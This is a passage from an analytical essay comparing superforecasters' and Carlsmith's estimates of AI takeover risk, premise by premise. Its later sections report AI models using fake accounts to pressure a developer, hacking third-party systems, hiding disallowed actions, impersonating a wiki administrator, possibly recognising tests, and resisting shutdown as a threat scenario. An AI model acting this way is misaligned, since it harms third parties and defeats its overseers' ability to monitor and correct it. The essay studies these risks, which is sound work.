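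It is also unclear how well the analysts' market represents expertise, because analysts may have traded on questions outside their fields, such as a Horn of Africa specialist trading on the price of the rouble. Another study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that the market's probabilities were closer to the truth than those in analysts' written reports, by 0.114 on average. But the reports expressed likelihoods in words, so five readers had to estimate the probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, challenged the finding, partly because readers whose own forecasts were poor also inferred poor forecasts from the reports.

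When technicalities and colleagues looked for studies comparing a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts, they found only one, which was unpublished and showed an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. They were almost certain that good forecasters beat the public and simple statistical models. They thought expertise might help considerably in complicated fields such as machine learning, but put only 40% confidence in this. The geopolitical record is therefore a good reason to trust superforecasters over an ordinary reader's hunch, but a much weaker reason to prefer their 1% to the 2.75% of the invited reviewers, many of whom knew the subject well.

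### From one year to several decades

The tournament's questions typically resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. The team closed its forecasts on Carlsmith's premises 47 years before their deadline.

Questions with a longer wait are harder to forecast, and they also delay feedback. Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's success partly to quick feedback, frequent updating and extra weight for people with good records, but nobody will get feedback on the later premises for decades, if ever. Good forecasters also start from how often similar things have happened, and it is hard to say which past events resemble a takeover by misaligned AI. Mellers and colleagues warn that a calm historical record can be misleading when rare, enormous events cause most of the damage.

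Brier scores are also a poor test of the skill that matters here, which is telling small probabilities apart. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025, a difference too small to notice in an average over ordinary questions. If two forecasters gave 1% and 5% to every one of a series of independent events, it would take roughly 70 to 120 events before the evidence favoured the better forecaster by 20 to 1. AI catastrophe is only one event. If someone now finds 1% and 5% equally credible, and no catastrophe happens by 2070, they should then be only 51% confident in the lower figure.

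The few studies of long-range forecasts have mixed results. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that Fye and colleagues judged 38% to 39% of technology forecasts successful when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% of longer-range ones. It also rates a set of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 as fairly accurate. None of these forecasters were superforecasters, and whether a forecast counts as successful depends heavily on how vague it was.

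*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) provides a little evidence that is more relevant. In a survey it describes, participants predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years ahead, and superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges that contained the answer. The paper also checks an older set of expert forecasts of attacks by various groups. The upper ends of the experts' ranges implied 5.4 attacks, and apparently one took place. The paper therefore favours superforecasters over specialists on biological catastrophe, though it notes that the evidence is scant. Nine years is still much shorter than 47 years, and specialists' overestimates of attacks don't show that specialists also overestimate AI risk.

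### Scored forecasts about AI

The most directly relevant forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them show how much AI surprised the participants.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
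|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did. All four failures stem from the rapid improvement of language models, though, so they are not independent.

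Superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about hydrogen. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups scored almost the same.

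Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat the rule. The 1% is also a median, taken from 33 people. A median removes many of the random errors that a single author like Carlsmith might make, and Mellers and colleagues found that averaging forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing such errors. If all 33 people underestimate how fast AI will progress, their median will too.

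More recent results look similar. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the average forecast of superforecasters, experts and the public. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

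Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts were somewhat closer, and that the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In his view, someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. His comparison is informal, and company leaders choose which predictions to make, so it is not a ranking of forecasting skill. But the superforecasters' errors are large and mostly underestimates. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September.

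People can forecast AI benchmarks reasonably well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in a survey about 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, by 20 points.

### Capability errors and Disempowerment

Raising the superforecasters' probability for Timelines, the obvious correction if they underestimate what AI will be able to do, would barely change their total. The team already gave that premise 80%, so raising it to 100% and leaving the other premises alone would take the overall estimate from 1% to 1.25%. The team's estimate would come near Carlsmith's only if the team had also underestimated Disempowerment, which it put at 5% and he put at 40%.

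Forecasters who expect slow progress will picture APS systems arriving late, with few years left before 2070 for anyone to lose control. They may also picture systems that stay only slightly better than people for years, which would give governments time to react after a trillion dollars of damage. If progress is faster, both assumptions make the risk look too low. No one knows how large the correction should be. On the four AI questions, the experts assigned the actual outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the team's 5% by the same factor, for lack of a better one, gives 12.5%, which is still less than a third of Carlsmith's figure.

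However, Disempowerment depends on how companies, governments and the public respond as well as on what AI can do. Here there is some evidence for the views of forecasters who expect slower change. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that there has been none. Someone sceptical of a rapid takeover would predict roughly what we see, with AI solving famous mathematical problems while most of the economy carries on as before. But the early years of a slower takeover would look the same, so this is only weak evidence for the forecasters' caution.

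The people who were right about capabilities have not earned the same trust on politics either. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Forecasters can extrapolate trends in computing power, but there is no obvious equivalent for legislation. Kokotajlo is the invited reviewer who gave Disempowerment 95%. His record is a good reason to listen to him on when APS systems will arrive, but not to adopt his view of what people will do about them.

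The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the more accurate tournament participants were less worried about long-term risk. It compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their risk estimates, and every correlation was close to zero. A modest link would be hard to detect, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and everyone in the tournament was already fairly good. But these data don't support deferring to superforecasters on the grounds that accurate people think the risk is low. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

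### Why Carlsmith moved only somewhat

In October 2023, Carlsmith gave several reasons for keeping his estimates well above the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone on long-range questions, where superforecasters' record is less proven. He had also already allowed for some disagreement of this kind, because he knew that many thoughtful people who had looked at AI risk thought it was lower than he did.

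The doubt about long-range questions is well founded, but it applies to Carlsmith's own estimate too. He has no scored record over several decades either, and he raised his overall probability from 5% to more than 10% within about a year. If nobody has demonstrated skill at this range, readers should be less sure of both his estimate and the superforecasters'. To prefer his, they would have to find his arguments better, and he has acknowledged that good forecasters may be better at weighing those arguments.

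He also saw that he could not ignore the result. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, or more confident in his worry, then lower numbers should reduce his worry or his confidence in it. Otherwise he would expect, before seeing the numbers, to become more worried on average, which is inconsistent. How far he should move depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose he started at 10% and higher numbers would have taken him to 18%. If he had expected lower numbers with 80% probability, he should fall to 8%, since 0.8 × 8 plus 0.2 × 18 is 10. If he had thought the two results equally likely, he should fall to 2%.

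Carlsmith said he would probably have expected superforecasters to give lower probabilities than his, which justifies a smaller update toward theirs. But he had not written down a forecast, and people easily believe in hindsight that they saw a result coming. He may also have expected lower numbers without expecting them to be a tenth of his own, in which case he had already allowed for only part of the gap.

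He counted the superforecasters' estimates as one sign that his view was unusual. Another was that financial markets and academic economists generally did not seem to expect AI to bring explosive economic growth soon. Together these made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. The superforecasters were answering his question, but expectations about growth are related to the risk only indirectly, because AI could take control without a long boom first, and investors might not price in a disaster if nobody would survive to profit from predicting it.

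The most convincing part of his response is his refusal to defer on Catastrophe, which he saw as largely a matter of ethics, but this justifies only part of the gap between his estimate and the team's. The team's figures imply a 2.5% chance of permanent disempowerment. Applying his 95% to that gives 2.4%, about half of his 2021 total and less than a quarter of the estimate he held by then. The rest of the gap comes mostly from High-impact failures and Disempowerment, where he cannot appeal to ethics.

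### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026 superforecasters no longer clearly led on the short-range questions on which they had built their reputation. In July, Alexander (2026) described companies that equip language models with tools for researching forecasts, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' on the only benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, which call for more judgement than extending a data series, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

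Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had answered in 2024 and that the AI systems were answering different questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its chief executive, Hatch, called for a contest on the same questions at the same time and invited any leading laboratory to take part. In *Not So Fast*, the company adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to its method. It also cites an earlier finding that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the model may have been copying them.

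The company sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the main weakness, which is that its statistical adjustment for differences between the two sets of questions becomes less reliable each year. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none.

The forecasting site Metaculus compares ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a lead well within chance, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Hatch insists that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters, and superforecasters might still win the contest he wants. But any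 human lead on ordinary questions now looks small. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, finds that language models are now hard for skilled forecasters to beat, though he works with a company that builds them. A year earlier, he had thought they could not compete with the best people.

This parity is a further reason to doubt that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The AI models on the institute's dashboard give a 12.3% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, about six times the superforecasters' median in 2022. Some of that gap must come from four years of news, and the dashboard uses general models instead of the specialised systems that top the rankings. Still, forecasters with similar short-range scores can disagree widely about long-range risks.

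### Whether anyone can score a conditional forecast

Five of Carlsmith's six premises are conditional, so if an earlier premise turns out false, the later forecasts can't be scored. The Disempowerment forecast counts only if misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage under the conditions the argument describes. The chance of that is about 10% by the team's medians and 13.5% by Carlsmith's figures. The chance that the conditions for the Catastrophe forecast are met is 0.5% by the team's medians, and people would then have to agree on ethics to score it.

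Even if the Disempowerment forecast did count, one outcome would not decide much. If the damage occurs and people are still in charge in 2070, the result would favour the team over Carlsmith by a factor of only 1.6, because the team gave that outcome 95% and Carlsmith gave it 60%. A takeover would favour Carlsmith by a factor of eight, but few people would then be able to use the result.

Researchers can measure how good a forecaster is at conditional questions in general by asking many of them and scoring those whose conditions come true. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought they were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a better test. So there is no basis yet for giving an AI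 system the six premises and treating its answers as equal to the team's.

The institute is also using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see the full range of outcomes after an event, or change one thing to see what it causes. An event can make an outcome more likely without causing it. A party may be more likely to win an election during a recession, so a bad economy after its victory would not show that the party had caused it. Carlsmith's premises need only forecasts of how likely an outcome is given an event. A trillion dollars of damage makes disempowerment more likely partly because it shows that the world has handled AI badly, and a forecaster should include that even though the damage did not cause the bad handling. Someone deciding whether a new law would reduce the risk needs a forecast of what the law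 would cause.

Skill in a game may not transfer to politics, and Freeciv cannot show how governments would treat a misaligned system. Real incidents can help a little more. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) remarks that the usual way to test forecasters, setting a deadline and waiting, is hardly satisfactory for human extinction. He sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses of money or life, which people can observe and which may be informative about larger ones. The same approach could work for conditional questions. For example, if a type of AI system causes a billion dollars of damage, will governments restrict it within a year? That question could resolve several times before 2070, and it concerns the response to failure, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most.

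## What events since 2023 show about each premise

Since the team closed its forecasts in spring 2023, companies have begun selling software that plans and acts for its users, and researchers have caught AI systems breaking into other people's computers without permission. These events are most relevant to Timelines and Incentives, which most of the superforecasters already thought likely. They show much less about the later premises, on which the superforecasters based their optimism.

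### Timelines

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness, or both. An APS system must have three properties, and planning is the easiest to establish in today's agents. A planner in his sense chooses actions to achieve an objective, but it need not have long-term goals, or any goals before someone gives it a task.

Commercial assistants now do this for ordinary errands. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) describes its Dots assistants as taking on "ongoing responsibilities", such as watching for apartments that suit someone's budget. A more alarming example comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to accept malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5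 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). That behaviour is hard to explain without something close to a plan and a model of how the developer would react.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling such agents "rogue" treats them as people and obscures the real issues. Carlsmith's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict its actions on that basis, whether or not it has an inner life.

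Strategic awareness requires a system to understand the effects of gaining or losing power and to use that understanding in its plans. Language models learn from vast amounts of text about computers, companies and AI, so they can easily answer questions on this subject, such as what would happen if someone switched them off. It is harder to tell whether they use this knowledge when they plan. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has had to investigate real misbehaviour that included attempts to cover up disallowed actions (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A system that hides what it did is probably acting on some prediction of how people would respond.

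The strongest case against calling current agents APS systems concerns advanced capability, because Carlsmith also wanted a system to almost fully automate the tasks at which it beats the best humans. AI has come far in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, as Todd recounts.

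Mathematics brings less direct power than engineering or hacking, both of which are on Carlsmith's list. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, including searches for security flaws, provided that progress is easy to verify. METR also estimates how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a person, can be for a model to complete it 80% of the time. Most forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

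These task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times contain a systematic error, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). A task length estimated at three hours could then be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress is better established than the task lengths.

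Current systems also fail in ways that matter for full automation. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. But the software tasks were not hard enough to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

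Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The disagreement is largely about how finely to divide work into tasks. Current agents may already qualify if finding security flaws counts as a task by itself, but not if the task is running a whole research programme, because people still do too much of that work. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold, which favours the narrower kind of task, so APS systems as he defines them probably exist already or are very close. The premise also requires only that they become feasible by 2070, which gives developers 44 years to supply whatever is missing.

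The team's 80% therefore looks too low. Five superforecasters gave figures of 5% to 20% in the solo round, and these look like serious errors unless the forecasters had much more capable systems in mind. The last column of the table divides each one's overall estimate by their figure for Timelines, to show what the estimate would be if Timelines were certain and nothing else changed.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Overall estimate | Overall estimate if Timelines were certain |
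|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert 2 | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| AI Expert 6 | 9% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| AI Expert 2 | 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | well below 0.5% | well below 3.3% |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Forecasters who were badly wrong about Timelines could still keep a low overall risk estimate. Wallace, the invited reviewer who gave Timelines 10%, is an exception because his answers imply a 20% risk once APS systems arrive.

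Applying this correction mechanically would be a mistake, however, because the probabilities for the later premises may also need to change. If today's agents barely qualify as APS systems, their existence is less alarming than the existence of machines that can run research programmes alone, so someone who had imagined the stronger systems might reasonably lower those probabilities. But early arrival also leaves more time before 2070 for something to go wrong, which is a reason to raise them.

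### Incentives

Companies are now competing to sell software that plans. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts its user connects. Its rivals include Meta's popular Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct.

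Companies may compete to offer agents even if people don't value them enough to cover their cost. Dots use a lot of computing power, and OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Before extending Dots to the cheaper plan, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that use less computing power. It says one newer model costs about a seventh as much as its predecessor on harder everyday tasks. OpenAI also turns Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, so the number of workplaces with access may overstate demand. But the premise concerns incentives to build and deploy agents, and OpenAI evidently thinks it has them, since it spends so heavily on agents.

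It is less clear whether these are incentives for APS systems in particular. A Dot can order groceries without outperforming the best humans at any task. AI companies' own use of agents is more relevant, because research and engineering are among the tasks that bring power. METR found agents doing significant engineering work at these companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list that includes the figure that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business.

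Carlsmith's main doubt about Incentives was that collections of narrow tools might do the valuable work without amounting to an APS system. Companies are combining models to build agents, as OpenAI does in Dots. Carlsmith would count such a combination as a planner if it planned as a whole. People are still involved in some steps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot starts a refund request only after its user approves. Carlsmith expected pressure for efficiency to weaken this kind of check as AI became faster and people slowed it down more.

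The team's 90% looks about right, or slightly low. Thorstad's 20% looks much too low, as do the 20% and 30% from two superforecasters. Raising the probability to 100% would multiply the team's total by only 1.1. It would multiply Thorstad's total by five, but the result would still be only 0.0001%.

### Alignment difficulty

In October 2023 Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems. There are now several candidates. Carlsmith lists hacking, impersonating humans and breaking out of a contained environment as power-seeking behaviours when designers do not intend them, and AI systems have since done all three.

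In its test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. In those four, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

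That mistake matters because Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned systems from mistaken ones. A model that attacks a real computer because it believes the computer is part of an exercise may only have made a factual error. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back, Mowshowitz reports. Misconfiguration is a less convincing explanation for the AISI test, where internet access was intentional, although Mythos 5 may still have treated the people it encountered as part of the exercise.

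The premise compares the difficulty of building a practically PS-aligned system with that of building a dangerous one that looks good enough to deploy, so even clear proof that one model was misaligned would not establish it. If the aligned system cost 10% more, the premise would be false, even if careless companies chose the dangerous one to save money. The premise would be true if the aligned system needed ten more years of research, even if researchers eventually succeeded.

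Developers know roughly what their existing systems cost to build, but not how much more it would cost to make them practically PS-aligned, because that depends on every input the systems will receive after deployment. Developers can learn from a single failure that a system falls short, but they cannot rule out future failures by testing.

Better behaviour in tests can be evidence for or against the premise, depending on its cause. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better, but they disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. Aligned systems are becoming easier to build if the cause is improved training, but if the newer models have learned to recognise tests, misaligned systems are becoming easier to mistake for safe ones, which makes the premise more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists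 as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The same report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. METR reviewed this part in October. Its best guess, given in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

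This is the most informative outside judgement so far, though it is based only on Anthropic's internal report and is, by its own description, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The low rating matters less here than the reason for it, which is limited capabilities. These protect people only until developers remove the limits, and the premise is about what happens with systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

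Developers cannot yet rely on alignment training to carry over to unfamiliar situations. Lindsey wrote in December that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Monitoring may also be getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

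More hopefully, AI may make alignment research easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could measure whether a method worked because public benchmarks already existed for these faults, but there is no comparable benchmark for whether a system would seize power if it could.

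Carlsmith described this gap in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), an essay he published before joining Anthropic later that year. He calls situations in which an AI system could succeed at going rogue "dangerous inputs", and those in which it could not "safe inputs". Good behaviour on safe inputs is only a first step. Researchers cannot give a system a real chance to take over just to see what it does, so they have to predict its behaviour on dangerous inputs, where poor generalisation would matter most, from its behaviour on safe ones.

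People who know current models well disagree about how aligned they are. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, considers most of them "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Another post is titled *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, and its readers disagreed about whether models try to hide their mistakes or influence the world beyond their assigned tasks.

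These events don't justify moving far from either Carlsmith's 40% or the team's 58%. The incidents make figures such as Thorstad's 0.1% harder to defend, because a probability that low nearly rules out competent systems that behave badly and still look worth deploying. They don't strengthen the case for 100%, which two superforecasters gave, because some training methods have worked better than a thorough pessimist would expect.

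### High-impact failures

No known incident of AI acting against its operators' wishes has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. It would take 100,000 incidents costing $10 million each to reach that threshold. Spread over the years from 2027 to 2070, a trillion dollars is about $23 billion a year, so the total could build up through failures much smaller than a global disaster but far more expensive than those so far.

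The premise also counts only damage by deployed systems, and the Claude incidents occurred in tests of models without their usual safeguards. Moody describes another case in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks, impersonating the site's administrator for some of their edits. This is a clearer example of AI systems acquiring something useful that nobody had given them, but controlling an old wiki gives them much less power than controlling a factory or a bank would.

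Harm that people do with AI doesn't count toward the premise. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A successful attack with such a weapon could cost trillions of dollars without making the premise true, because the system would be serving the attacker's aims rather than seeking power for its own. Some cases would be harder to classify. If a criminal directed an agent to attack one company and the agent broke into hundreds more to improve its chances, part of the damage might count.

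The number of incidents is also hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic's broadest search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which automated screening passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. AISI's nine in 43 is a much higher proportion, but most of Anthropic's transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach an outside system. Neither proportion predicts how often agents will misbehave once millions of people give them access to email and bank accounts.

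For the later forecasts, the response to these failures matters more than their number. Anonymous 1, the reviewer who gave High-impact failures only 10%, expected small accidents to bring corrections before large ones occurred. Some corrections have followed. AISI's hacking tests no longer include open internet access as standard. Anthropic notified the affected parties, widened its search and published its findings. Moody also reports growing calls from researchers to slow AI development.

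Other responses fit Carlsmith's pessimism better. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident many months before it became public. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

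So far the corrections have been fairly easy. Turning off internet access in a test is a much smaller step than withdrawing a profitable agent that millions of people use. The incidents therefore do not decide between the team's 25% and Carlsmith's 65%. They count against the most extreme answer, AI Expert 8's one in 100,000. Agents already take harmful actions nobody requested, and companies are giving them more access to the outside world. A forecaster would need extraordinary confidence in future safeguards to rule out a trillion dollars of damage over 44 years.

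### Disempowerment and Catastrophe

The disempowerment premise remains untested because it applies only if misaligned APS systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and they have not. People are still in control in 2026, but this was equally likely under Carlsmith's 40% and the team's 5%, so it does not support one estimate over the other.

Earlier signs could still change these estimates. The most worrying would be an agent that kept running, copied itself and acquired money or computing power for weeks while capable people tried to stop it. The same behavior would be weaker evidence if nobody was looking for the agent. In the wiki incident, agents acted without permission for some time before the public heard of it, but the incident did not show that they can withstand a determined effort to remove them.

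The speed of AI research also matters. If AI systems automate most of the work of building their successors, governments may have months rather than years to respond after a serious failure. METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, which makes this more pressing, though METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A sharp acceleration in research would look less threatening if developers kept finding and fixing dangerous behaviour just as quickly.

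Outside access matters too, because people cannot respond to failures they do not know about. In a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. More such access would be a reason to lower the estimate for Disempowerment, and heavier redactions or further undisclosed incidents would be reasons to raise it.

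Only strong evidence would bring the two sides together. Suppose an event is twice as likely in a world heading for disempowerment as in one where people would keep control. Seeing it should raise the team's 5% to about 9.5% and Carlsmith's 40% to 57%. For the team to reach 40%, the event would have to be nearly 13 times as likely in the dangerous world. A long struggle to shut down an agent might be evidence that strong, but a break-in during a misconfigured test is much weaker.

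No incident can settle Catastrophe in the same way, because the premise depends partly on what makes a future valuable. Evidence about the values and possible consciousness of AI systems could still change some people's answers. evhub, for instance, would probably prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection to what an average person would, but considers it a close call. If a system like that took over, the future might be less bleak than Carlsmith's 95% implies.

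The Catastrophe premise is about systems that have already caused enormous damage and taken power that people did not want to give them. Their values would probably be worse than those of the best-behaved current model. Evidence that aligned systems have good values is therefore mostly a reason to lower the probability of Alignment difficulty. Lowering the probability of Catastrophe would require evidence that even systems whose training had failed tended to care about people or something else worth preserving.
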